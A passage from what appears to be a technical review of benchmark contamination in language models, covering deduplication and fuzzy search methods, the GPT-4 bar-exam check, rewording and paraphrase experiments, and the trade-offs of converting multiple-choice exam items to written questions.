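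The team did not remove other repeats. The two banks, one for each main type of reactor, overlap so much that only 3,227 of the 4,289 texts are distinct, so many questions appeared in the training set more than once. The exams also repeat questions, and the 573 exam questions with an exact match in the banks came from only 472 distinct texts. Keeping the repeats makes sense when the aim is to reproduce real exams, but the test's 697 scored questions then provide less independent evidence than 697 distinct questions would.

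Reworded questions were the larger problem. The NRC built each 50-question exam from 40 bank questions, five substantially modified bank questions and five new ones. Exact matching cannot link a modified question to its original, so the originals stayed in the training set. The team therefore compared the 124 scored questions without an exact match to every training question, measuring similarity by shared three-character sequences. Of the 124, 62 had a similarity above 0.90 and another 31 had one between 0.75 and 0.90. The team read them and found that some were nearly identical to training questions and others had real changes.

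Dropping all 93 questions changed the best version's accuracy only from 79.77% to 79.80%, which implies that the model got about 80% of the 93 right as well. It also passed nine exams instead of eight. These results are good evidence that the 93 questions did not inflate the score.

However, the team ran the similarity check only on questions that had no exact match. For the other 573, the team deleted the exact copies from the bank but did not look for reworded versions, which may still be there. The paper's statement that the scores measure "generalization to unseen questions rather than recall of the question bank" is therefore hard to accept. The search also covered only the data that the team added. The NRC's banks and exams are public, and only Google could say whether they were in Gemma's original training data. Gemma scored 51.94% before the fine-tuning, so it had at least not memorized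 most of the answers.

*RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in material that the team generated itself to train and test a cybersecurity model. The team had language models turn 28,637 documents into about 266,000 training conversations, and used the same documents to produce a benchmark of 30,000 multiple-choice and 240 open questions. It then deleted every synthetic training example whose question had a similarity above 0.9 to a benchmark question. This removed roughly 900 examples, equal to 2.96% of the benchmark's size and 0.31% of the training corpus.

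This step removes close copies of the questions, but a training conversation can still contain the fact behind a question without resembling it. RedSage was also trained directly on the documents from which the questions were written, which gives it an advantage over the other models in the comparison.

### Searching someone else's corpus

Outsiders have searched public text for exam questions since at least 2023. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), which presents a benchmark built from an Indian engineering entrance exam, searched public web corpora for the questions and asked GPT-4 to complete them from their opening words. The two checks suggested contamination of about 6%.

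Public corpora are now so large that even exact matching takes careful engineering. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that also finds matches with changed, added or missing words. It searches FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text, usually in under 0.3 seconds. The tool works through the query word by word, listing similar sequences at each step and discarding those that never occur in the corpus, which keeps the list from growing too large.

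The tool represents each word by a list of numbers. Write cᵢ for the cosine similarity between the i-th word of the query and the word in its place. The similarity of the two sequences is then

1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000.

The worst-matching word dominates. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals" the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85, and the formula gives 0.62. If only one word differs, the result is simply the similarity of that pair of words. (Added and missing words carry a separate penalty, which is small for words like "the".)

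To check a benchmark question, the team took every run of ten tokens and looked for a match with a similarity of at least 0.6. It flagged the question if at least 80% of the runs had a match. Every ten-word run of the networking stem includes the "50", so the tool would flag the "fifty" version if "50" and "fifty" have a similarity of at least 0.6, and miss it otherwise. The same threshold applies to "50" and "100" in the "100" version.

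Yoneda and colleagues searched a corpus for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of them, or 13.2%. Soft matching added 36, and the team read each one. Seven were false alarms, 18 had small changes of wording or punctuation, and 11 had the same text with different numbers. One of the 11 gives the sum and difference of two numbers and asks for the larger. The corpus contained the same problem with other numbers, followed by its solution.

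The 36 extra matches are not evidence that rewording is rare. The team calls the 18 cases "semantic contamination", but the changes it describes, such as an inserted comma or a missing word, would make them near-duplicates as the term is used here. The tool compares texts word by word and cannot match "U.S." with "United States", so it would be unlikely to match the branch-office version of the networking item.

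Searching the web covers more recent pages and costs less than searching training data. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a search engine to check 135 multiple-choice cryptography questions. The team had taken them from university exams and public practice sites and rewritten them all, changing numbers, wording and the order of the options. For each question, it retrieved the top ten DuckDuckGo results and measured the share of five-word runs that the question had in common with the closest page. The median was zero. Twelve questions scored above 0.3, including four above 0.5.

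The new wording was mostly absent from the pages the search returned, but models may still have seen the questions, since some of the originals came from public websites. If the team had also searched for the original wording, it would have learned how many of the questions were easy to find before the rewriting. That search would still have covered only ten pages per question and only what the search engine shows today.

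Searching the web discloses the questions to the search company. A team whose license forbids this disclosure can download a public corpus and search it locally, if the team has the equipment. The SoftMatcha 2 search index for the FineWeb-Edu corpus, for example, takes up 21.6 terabytes.

### The check on GPT-4's bar exam

The best-known search for exam questions in training data concerned the Uniform Bar Exam, a US licensing exam for new lawyers. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 200 official multiple-choice questions, six essay questions and two practical tasks. It scored about 297 out of 400, and 270 is enough to pass almost everywhere the exam is used. The researchers could not search GPT-4's training data themselves, so OpenAI searched it and reported that it contained none of the questions.

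To check whether exam questions appeared in GPT-4's training data, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the questions and the training text, then picked three random 50-character strings from each question (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). It counted a question as contaminated if any of its three strings appeared in a training document.

Without spaces and symbols, the networking stem has 69 characters, with the "50" at positions 30 and 31. Every 50-character substring of the stem includes the "50", so whichever three OpenAI had picked, none would have matched the "fifty" version.

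Bar exam questions are much longer, so a single change does less to hide them, and the result depends more on which strings are chosen at random. If edits have broken half the 50-character strings in a long question, each pick has an even chance of missing, and all three miss one time in eight. A thorough paraphrase would leave no 50-character string intact, so the rule would always miss it.

The report acknowledges that small differences can hide a copy and that the rule can raise false alarms. OpenAI searched only for the question or its context, not the answers. It did not search the human-feedback data from the later training stage, which it thought too small to contain any particular question.

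The same check flagged 39% of the questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and 18.5% of 1,080 questions from the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a question bank that the American College of Physicians sells to doctors. If even half of the medical matches were real, the training data contained about 9% of these paid questions. GPT-4 did no better on the flagged medical questions (73.0%) than on the others (75.1%), and it did much worse on the flagged LSAT questions (64.1%) than on the others (83.6%). OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall. But the comparison may be a poor test of memorization, because the LSAT gap suggests that the flagged questions were harder or that the rule had matched reading passages and not the questions about them.

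An outsider could verify only part of this, by repeating the exam or searching the public web for the questions. The essay questions and practical tasks are public, and anyone can buy the multiple-choice questions from an authorized reseller, although Katz and colleagues could not release them. Only OpenAI could repeat the search of the training data or see which strings it had used. Even the number of questions is unclear, because the report gives it as 400, which is the exam's maximum score. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a newsletter article, called the method "superficial and sloppy" and said that OpenAI's lack of transparency made it impossible to answer with certainty. The criticism of the method is fair for paraphrases, but the rule should work well for word-for-word copies of long questions.

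### Matches that nobody copied

Developers now train on large amounts of synthetic text, which is written by models. The K2-Horizon team lists synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one way test questions can get into a training set. A model might also produce a close match to an exam question without having seen it, because there are only so many sensible questions on a narrow topic.

Wang, Prendergast and Lottridge (2025), in *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era*, tested whether outsiders with a chatbot could write questions like those of the American Board of Family Medicine. GPT-4o wrote 40 questions using the board's confidential guidelines, exam plan and sample questions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 120 from public descriptions of what family doctors do. The team then compared the two sets of questions using embeddings from two models trained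 on medical text.

The average similarity was 0.56 with one embedding model and 0.70 with the other, but it differed greatly by topic. Claude's questions about high blood pressure, a topic that leaves less room for variety, had average similarities of 0.77 and 0.87 to the board-guided ones, whereas its questions about vaccination had only 0.43 and 0.42.

The study gives some support to the idea that matches can be accidental, but an average similarity of 0.87 doesn't mean that any two questions were the same. Two questions about high blood pressure share most of their vocabulary even if they have different correct answers. The team also compared generated questions with other generated questions, not with items from live exams.

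The results also show that the same similarity threshold can flag different numbers of matches depending on the embedding model. The team treats 0.65 to 0.79 as high similarity, 0.80 to 0.89 as very high and worth an expert's attention, and 0.90 or more as a near-duplicate. In its tables, three of the 12 combinations of topic and chatbot exceed 0.65 with one embedding model, and nine do with the other. A threshold such as RedSage's 0.9 therefore means little until someone has tested it on known copies with the embedding model being used.

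The likelihood of an accidental match depends on the item. A small office network has at most a few hundred plausible sizes, so a model that writes thousands of subnetting exercises will probably write the one about 50 hosts. A model is very unlikely to invent a patient with the same history and test results as the patient in a long medical question.

### Estimating what a search missed

If a team has planted altered copies in a corpus and counted how many its search finds, it can estimate how many real copies the search missed. Suppose a search correctly flags F of a benchmark's N items, and finds a share r of the planted copies. The number of exposed items is then about F/r. After the team drops the flagged items, the exposed share of the rest is

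F(1/r − 1)/(N − F).

Suppose a search flags 60 items in a 1,000-item benchmark, all correctly, and finds 40% of the copies in planted tests. About 60/0.4 = 150 items were therefore exposed, and removing the flagged items leaves about 90 exposed items among the remaining 940. If the model's accuracy is 25 percentage points higher on exposed items than it would be without the leak, then by the inflation formula given earlier, the original score was 0.15 × 25 = 3.75 points too high. The cleaned score is still 90/940 × 25, or about 2.4 points, too high, so removing every match eliminated only about a third of the inflation.

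The estimate depends heavily on r:

| Share of copies the search finds | Items exposed | Exposed items left among 940 | Remaining inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75 | 15 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 150 | 90 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 300 | 240 | 6.4 |

Planted copies may not resemble the real ones, which is the weak point of this method. An n-gram search finds nearly all exact copies and almost no thorough paraphrases, so r, the share of copies found, depends on the mix that the testers plant. If people who post exam questions reword them more than the testers did, the true r is lower and the remaining inflation is higher. Reporting a separate r for each kind of change is better than reporting one overall figure.

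When a search flags nothing, the formula gives zero for any r, so a different calculation is needed. If k items were exposed and the search had an independent chance r of finding each, it would miss all of them with probability (1 − r)^k. With r = 0.4 and k = 6, this is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If the search finds 40% of a certain kind of copy, a result of zero is strong evidence against more than a handful of them. If it never finds a certain kind of paraphrase, r is zero and it misses them all, however many there are. OpenAI did not describe testing its rule on planted items, so its result of zero for the bar exam is good evidence against exact copies in the data it searched but no evidence about thorough paraphrases.

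## Training experiments on whether rewording protects a benchmark

Searches miss many copies, so many benchmark makers also reword their questions, hoping that memorized answers will no longer help. Researchers can test this by training a model on known questions and measuring how much it gains on reworded ones. These experiments are the best evidence on rewording because the researchers know exactly what they added to the training data. However, most use small models, and many show the model the questions more often than an accidental leak would.

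### Making and checking a paraphrase

A careful paraphrase of an exam question takes six steps.

1. The maker lists what has to stay the same: the key, every number and unit, negatives such as "except", conditions such as "at least", and any technical term that the question tests.
2. A language model receives this list with the question and writes several new versions of the stem and options.
3. Software discards versions that are too close to the original.
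4. Software shuffles the options and updates the key. An option such as "both A and B" needs new letters, and so does any explanation that refers to options by letter.
5. A second model compares each version with the original and looks for anything added, dropped or changed.
6. A subject-matter expert decides the doubtful cases and reads a random sample of the rest.

An acceptable new stem for the networking item would be "A subnet must supply no fewer than 50 usable host addresses and leave as few as possible unused. Which prefix length fits?" It shares no five-word sequence with the original, and /26 is still the only correct answer.

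Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a similar procedure on questions without answer options. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several rewordings of each question. Software kept a rewording only if the words it shared with the original made up less than 80% of the shorter text. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model tested whether each version followed from the other. To check the procedure, five annotators compared about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

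An error rate of 2% to 8% would be high for an exam. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, 20 to 80 might no longer have the right answer key. Using a second judge model helps reduce faulty rewordings. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GPT-4.1-mini's usual result on the rewordings differed from its result on the original for 2.7% of questions. When another judge model also had to approve each rewording, the figure fell to about 2% or less, depending on the judge. Some of the differences may therefore have come from faulty paraphrases rather than unstable answers.

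### How the meaning drifts

A small change in a condition can alter which options are correct, as these rewordings of the networking item show.

| Change to the stem | Options that now fit | Effect on the item |
|---|---|---|
| "at least 50" becomes "no fewer than 50" | /26 | none |
| "with the fewest wasted" disappears | /25 and /26 | two correct answers |
| "at least 50" becomes "at most 50", and "with the fewest wasted" disappears | /27 and /28 | the key is wrong |
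| "usable host addresses" becomes "addresses" | /26 | none |

The last change is harmless only because of the number in the stem. If the question asked for 63 usable host addresses, the key would be /25, since a /26 has only 62. Removing the word "usable" would change the key to /26, which has 64 addresses in total. A rule that is safe for one item can therefore make another item's key wrong.

Testing equivalence in both directions catches conditions dropped in rewording. If the rewording omits "with the fewest wasted", any prefix that answers the original question also answers the reworded one, so a test in that direction alone could miss the omission. Testing the other direction catches it, because /25 answers the reworded question but not the original.

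Models also add information when they reword questions. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asked only at what age one can vote. The rewriting method added background on elections and limited the question to the United States, which made the original answer wrong. The new version reads well, so a reviewer who hadn't seen the original would have no reason to object.

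Benchmark makers can also have several strong models answer both versions of each item and flag any item on which the models switch to the same new option. They should use these flags only to choose items for an expert to read, because dropping every item that models get wrong would make the benchmark easier for those models.

### The case for rewording

MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and many developers' training data may include it. In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built an alternative that they call contamination-free. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public web pages rather than rewording MMLU's. They then removed broken and repeated questions and sampled 50,000 with a chosen spread of difficulty. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude rated the quality of these questions, and the team kept 20,000.

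The team then used GPT-4o to reword each stem and software to shuffle the options, leaving a final "none of the above" or "all of the above" in place. The software also replaced one option, sometimes the correct one, with "None of the other choices" in about half of the questions. The team published 10,000 questions for validation and kept the other 10,000 as a closed test.

All 50 models in the main comparison scored lower on the closed test than on MMLU. OpenAI's o1 fell from 92.3% to 80.3% and GPT-4o from 88.0% to 73.4%. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that contamination had raised the MMLU scores. But they also tested three models on the new questions before and after applying each rule, so the total drop can be divided into four parts.

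| Source of the fall, in percentage points | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, before any rule | 8.2 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Rewording the stem | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Shuffling the options | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Replacing an option | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Total | 14.6 | 13.2 | 11.0 |

Rewording accounts for one or two points of the fall. Most of it comes from using different questions, which the team chose to be harder, and from replacing the answer options, which the team says also makes questions harder.

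Applying the same three rules to MMLU itself gives better evidence of contamination. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost 8.2 points on MMLU and 6.4 on the new questions, while the other two models each lost over two points more on MMLU than on the new questions. This is what one would expect if the models had memorized some of MMLU, though the effect is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

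The top five models hold the same places in both rankings, and the rank correlation, calculated from the published ranks, is about 0.98 (1 would mean the same order). The team nevertheless says that the rankings changed considerably. Qwen2-72B fell seven places and Gemma 2 27B rose six, but most of the movement was between models with similar scores.

A score can also fall after rewording for reasons unrelated to contamination. Faghih and colleagues found that models often switch between right and wrong answers when the wording changes. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote across the different wordings. The score barely changed because about 4% of the questions went from right to wrong and about 4% went from wrong to right. Memorizing the original wording could explain only the switches from right to wrong.

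Zhao and colleagues checked 100 reworded questions against the originals and judged about 99% successful. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be around 5%, or 1,000 of the 20,000 questions. One published validation question asks what functions a diode can perform. The keyed answer is "Demodulator", but "Rectifier", the best-known use of a diode, is also an option. The paper doesn't give the original wording, so the original question may have had the same fault.

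Splitting the benchmark into open and closed halves is a good idea in principle. Models scored almost the same on both before publication, so a later gap would suggest that a developer had trained on the open half. The absence of a gap would not rule this out, because training on one half can also raise scores on the other, as it did with MuSR. Keeping one half closed protects only its new wording, since the original questions came from public web pages.

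### What training on reworded questions does to scores

An early experiment showed that a model can learn the answers to test questions from paraphrases of them. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a model reword the MMLU test questions, trained Llama 2 on the reworded versions, and tested it on the originals.

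| Training material | Llama 2 7B on MMLU | Llama 2 13B on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.3% | 54.8% |
| Reworded stems and options | 82.0% | 85.9% |
| Reworded stems, original options | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| The test questions themselves | 100% | 100% |

The smaller model gained 54.7 points from training on the exact questions and 36.7 from training on fully reworded ones, so about two thirds of the gain remained after rewording. When the answer options stayed the same, about four fifths remained. Even training on Chinese translations of the questions raised the smaller model's score to between 74% and 91%.

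The team also tested a filter that looks for shared runs of ten words. It caught none of the reworded questions in three MMLU subjects, partly because the team's method is to reword a question again whenever a filter detects the previous version. The result shows that it is easy to write paraphrases that escape a word-matching filter, but not that every paraphrase on the web would escape one.

The experiment is limited as evidence about reworded benchmarks in two ways. The models went through the questions 16 times, which is closer to deliberate cheating than to an accidental leak. Yang and colleagues also trained on the paraphrase and tested on the original, whereas the maker of a reworded benchmark needs to know what happens when a model is trained on the original and tested on the paraphrase. It would be surprising if the results were completely different, but the figures may differ.

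### Semantic duplicates in real training data

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for this kind of leak in the training data for Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They searched a 1% sample of the text from the first training stage and all of the data from the later stages, then had a model judge the closest matches. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP and for about 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming site Codeforces. The model missed some duplicates that people had recognized, so the real number of duplicates is probably higher.

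Olmo's developers had filtered their data to remove test questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced that filter, it removed 5.8% of the confirmed Codeforces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. OpenAI's 50-character rule for GPT-4 removed 6.5% and 0.3%. Filters can also miss exact copies, through a mistake or an omission. About half of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, were in the Olmo data word for word.

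The team saw its largest gains on MuSR, using 250 murder mysteries that the benchmark's makers had generated from logical outlines. To make semantic duplicates, the team wrote new stories from the same outlines, sometimes after changing one or more branches that did not affect the solution. Training on duplicates of half the mysteries raised accuracy from 66.0% to as much as 87.9%, and training on exact copies raised it no higher.

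The team also tested the model on True Detective, a separate set of mysteries, to see whether it had become better at solving mysteries in general. Accuracy stayed between 28% and 30%, but guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. The small effect of training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates, mentioned earlier, is also weak evidence. The highest similarity to MuSR in the Olmo data was only about 0.4, so the experiment doesn't show what training on other mysteries much like MuSR would do.

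A further experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. The team estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. It added MuSR duplicates to ordinary training data at that rate and compared the resulting models with models trained on clean data. After ten passes, the Olmo 3 model trained with duplicates scored 16.9 points higher than its clean counterpart on the mysteries with duplicates and 11.4 points higher on the others. Two Qwen models showed similar leads. Part of Olmo 3's lead on the other mysteries came from the clean model getting worse.

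The effect varied by benchmark. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly raised accuracy, and one heavily altered version lowered it. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the duplicated problems and 2.4 points on the rest, while semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively. The "17pp vs 9pp" in the paper's summary refers to the gains on the duplicated problems. The semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised accuracy on a different programming benchmark by almost 12 points, so the model seems to have learned something about programming.

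The MuSR mysteries all follow one pattern, so training on some helps with the rest. A certification exam, however, covers hundreds of separate facts and procedures. Training on a reworded question about IP addresses should help with that question and perhaps with other subnetting questions, but is unlikely to help with one about wireless security. The large gains on unseen mysteries may therefore overstate the effect on an exam, so the gain on the leaked questions themselves is more relevant.

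### Measuring the trade-off

Sun and colleagues trained models on original questions and tested them on changed ones, which is the direction that matters to benchmark makers. They started with 14 open models and kept the ten that passed three contamination tests on all five benchmarks in the study. They then compared 20 ways of changing the questions.

The team contaminated each model in two ways. In the mild version, they trained the model for one pass on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 unrelated examples, to imitate a careless leak. In the intensive version, they trained it for three passes on the benchmark alone, to imitate cheating.

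The study defines two measures. Fidelity is how closely a changed benchmark gives an uncontaminated model the same results as the original. Resistance is how little a model's results on the changed benchmark benefit from training on the original. Let H be the share of questions on which two sets of results differ, with each answer marked simply right or wrong. Then

fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on original, clean model on changed version)

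resistance = 1 − H(clean model on changed version, contaminated model on changed version).

Suppose a benchmark has five questions, and 1 stands for a right answer.

| Model and version | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean model, changed version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contaminated model, changed version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The clean model's results differ on one question, so fidelity is 0.8. The two models' results on the changed version differ on two questions, so resistance is 0.6. Comparing question by question is stricter than comparing total scores, which can be equal even when a model gets different questions right.

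These are some of the results for MMLU, averaged over the ten models.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Some words replaced by synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| New sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.858 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| Options in a new order | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
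| Added context, reworded stem and options | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| The same, plus extra distractors and a new order | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question testing recall of related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Light rewording gave almost no protection. After a mild leak, 11.8% of the results on the unchanged questions differed from the clean model's. Replacing words with synonyms reduced this only to 11.2%. The heaviest rewording reduced it to 9.9% but also changed the clean models' results on 31% of the questions. Only new questions gave high resistance to leaks, but GPT-4 or a similar model had to supply their answers, some of which were wrong.

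Some heavy methods did significantly better than no change on some benchmarks, but none did so on all five benchmarks. Sun and colleagues conclude that no existing method combines high fidelity with high resistance.

Both measures can mislead. Just reordering the answer options lowered fidelity to 0.814, although the content of the questions was unchanged. The models, which had between 3 and 34 billion parameters, evidently gave unstable answers, so low fidelity doesn't prove that a rewording is bad. Larger models might be more stable. Resistance can be high simply because the new questions are very easy, since clean and contaminated models will then both get nearly all of them right.

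A resistance of 0.901 means 9.9% of the results changed, so the leak can't have raised the score by more than 9.9 points. The actual increase may be smaller, because resistance counts changes in either direction.

### Why an answer can survive a new wording

A model may have memorized a question's exact wording and the letter of its answer. Rewording the stem and shuffling the options will usually stop this from helping. But the model may also have learned the answer itself, such as that 50 hosts need a /26 subnet, and this will help with any rewording that keeps the same correct answer.

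A paraphrase has to preserve a question's meaning so that the answer key stays correct, but that meaning also lets a model use an answer it has learned. Similarly, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* argues that developers who train a model not to respond to the original questions or keywords may fail to block reworded versions.

In the first example of the inflation formula, the leak made the score 5 points too high. If two thirds of the model's advantage on the leaked items remains after rewording, the score is still 3.3 points too high.

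For questions about a single fact, rewording can do even less. One MMLU question asks which disease doctors treat with recombinant alpha-iduronidase, an enzyme, and the answer is Hurler syndrome. A model that learned this from a leaked question knows the same fact as one that learned it from a medical textbook, so no rewording can distinguish the two. If many such questions have leaked, the score is still misleading, because the test is supposed to represent the whole subject and the model will know the tested facts better than the rest.

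### Does rewording help against accidental leaks?

Defenders of rewording can reply that most leaks are accidental. A web crawl might pick up a question once or twice in its original wording, and a model trained on so few copies may memorize little beyond the exact text. Rewording could then remove most of the advantage gained from the leak, even if it fails when a developer deliberately trains on the test.

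Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, provide some support for rewording. They analyzed published results from versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained on test questions, comparing how much accuracy each version and a clean model lost when the questions were paraphrased. Models trained on the original questions lost 18.7 points more than the clean model, so paraphrasing removed a large advantage. Models trained for only one pass through the questions lost 6.2 points more than the clean model. Models trained on the benchmarks' ordinary practice data showed no such extra loss.

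The figures are not enough to work out how much of the advantage remained after paraphrasing. They also seem more favorable to rewording than Sun and colleagues' results, where light rewording did almost nothing even after a mild leak. The two studies used different models, benchmarks, paraphrases, training and measures, so it is hard to say which is the better guide to exam questions.

Results on RepliQA, one of Sun and colleagues' own benchmarks, also support the reply. Its questions are about invented people and places, so models can't have learned the facts anywhere else. After a mild leak, 29% of the results on the original wording differed from the clean model's. New sentence structures reduced this to 22%, the heaviest rewording to 13%, and translation into Chinese to 3%. When a model has only recently learned an obscure fact, its memory seems to depend partly on the wording. The same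 may be true for questions about a minor feature of one company's firewall, but it is less likely for questions about well-known facts, which appear in many forms in training data.

Rewording protects a benchmark only while the new wording stays private. In Xiao and Cheng's analysis, models trained on the paraphrases did relatively better on them than on the originals, by 9.1 points. Only newly written questions revealed this kind of leak.

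Xiao and Cheng also compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased versions of four benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They conclude that contamination raises these models' scores by similar amounts and so doesn't change their ranking. The result on ranking is convincing for these models, which include Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 and are now old. But the evidence doesn't establish that contamination raised their scores by similar amounts, because the method can't detect contamination that all the models share, and the ranking would also have stayed the same if there had been no contamination.

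People use exam benchmarks to find out whether a model would pass, so scores that are all too high can mislead them even if the ranking of models is stable.

Rewording is worth doing when the originals are public and the new version can stay private, but expectations should be modest. It should reduce the benefit of exact copies and may help with obscure facts, but it can't remove the benefit of having learned the answer. Heavier rewording protects better but also needs more expert checking. A changed score on the reworded version doesn't by itself show that the rewording worked. On HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks Xiao and Cheng used, even clean models lost about 21 points because the paraphrases were harder.

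### Does a benchmark favor the model that reworded it?

If one model rewords every question, the new wording may be easier for that model to understand, and also for other models from the same developer or models trained on its output. The clearest evidence of such a bias comes from tests that models write from scratch.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test and then translate all the texts. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, it ranked itself first on average, between 0.26 and 0.55 places higher out of three than it ranked on the other models' tests. When an independent program did the grading, the gain fell to between 0.09 and 0.24 places. *Silencer* (2025) also reports this kind of bias in tests of math and language understanding, though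 some models did worse than expected on model-written tests.

These results may not carry over to reworded exam questions. Xu and colleagues mainly used languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models wrote repetitively. They argue that each model's habits matter much less in widely used languages. A model that rewords an existing question with a fixed answer key also has less freedom than one that invents a test. Multiple-choice answers also don't need a model to grade them.

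The few figures on rewording itself show no clear advantage for the model that did the rewording. GPT-4o reworded the stems for MMLU-CF, and its own score on the new questions fell by 1.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.5 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a relative of GPT-4o, lost 2.2. Applying the same rule to MMLU lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points and Llama's by 1.8.

In Faghih and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 5.3 points lower across them than on the original questions. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points and Qwen3 32B lost 5.4. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the three models lost 2.4, 2.6 and 3.9 points, respectively. If models had a large advantage on paraphrases they wrote themselves, it would probably have shown up here, but neither study was designed to test for one, and a bias of a point or so could easily have gone unnoticed.

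Benchmark makers could measure the bias by having two models from different developers, A and B, each reword the same questions. Write s(A, B) for model A's score on the version that B reworded. The combined advantage that the two models get from their own wording is

[s(A, A) − s(A, B)] − [s(B, A) − s(B, B)].

Suppose model A scores 80% on its own version and 78% on B's, while model B scores 75% on A's version and 74% on its own. Both models score higher on A's version, A by two points and B by one. The difference of one point is the models' combined advantage on their own versions. This calculation cancels out differences in the models' ability and in the difficulty of the two versions. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Faghih and colleagues made this comparison.

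## Comparing the same questions in multiple-choice and written form

Even after rewording, a multiple-choice item still shows the right answer among its options. Benchmark makers can remove the options by converting the item to a generative format, in which the model writes its own answer. They then have to make sure the question still has only one good answer, and someone has to judge whether each written answer is right.

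### What the options give away

Options most obviously help a model by letting it guess. A model that knows a share p of the answers and guesses the rest among k options scores p + (1 − p)/k. On a four-option exam, a model that knows 60% of the answers therefore scores about 70%. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) similarly adds the expected gain from random guessing to each model's written score. If a model scores 60% in writing and 80% with four options, guessing explains only half of the gap.

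Elimination may explain some of the rest. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, print a question that lists three statements about complications of chemotherapy. The options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows that statement 3 is false can rule out three options. The remaining two, "1, 2" and "2 only", both include statement 2, so a candidate who also knows that statement 1 is true can get the mark without knowing anything about statement 2.

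A candidate can also work back from the choices. Someone who has forgotten how to find the prefix length for 50 hosts can calculate the usable addresses for /25, /26, /27 and /28, then pick the smallest subnet that fits. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer popular benchmarks' questions from the choices alone. An overlong correct option, like those in FormationEval, is one hint that would allow this.

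Adding options makes these tricks less useful. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from Swiss law school exams, includes versions of 385 questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. Each question has five statements, which can be true or false in 32 combinations. The longest version lists every combination, so the selection of options provides no clues to the answer. The chance of guessing correctly also falls from 25% with 4 options to about 3% with 32.

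### Converting an item to a written question

A conversion takes five steps.

1. Keep only the items that a person could answer without the options.
2. Rewrite the stem so that it stands alone and doesn't hint at the answer.
3. Write a reference answer based on the key.
4. List the other answers that deserve full marks.
5. Choose a grading rule, and try it on sample answers before scoring any model.

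The first step removes many items. *Med-R³* (2025), which describes a medical question-answering system, has a useful checklist for the model that sorts the questions. Each question must still make sense without its options and have one best answer, not a range or a vague value. Questions that ask for the "least likely" option are unsuitable. "Which of these statements is true?" is also unsuitable, because any true sentence would be a correct answer without the list.

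Other items look suitable but are not. One sample exam for software testers asks for an example of a typical input device for games and offers a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick, with the touch screen as the correct answer. Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) report in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* that all 60 models they tested got it wrong. A model that had to write its own answer could reasonably write "joystick", and a grader using the answer key would mark that wrong too.

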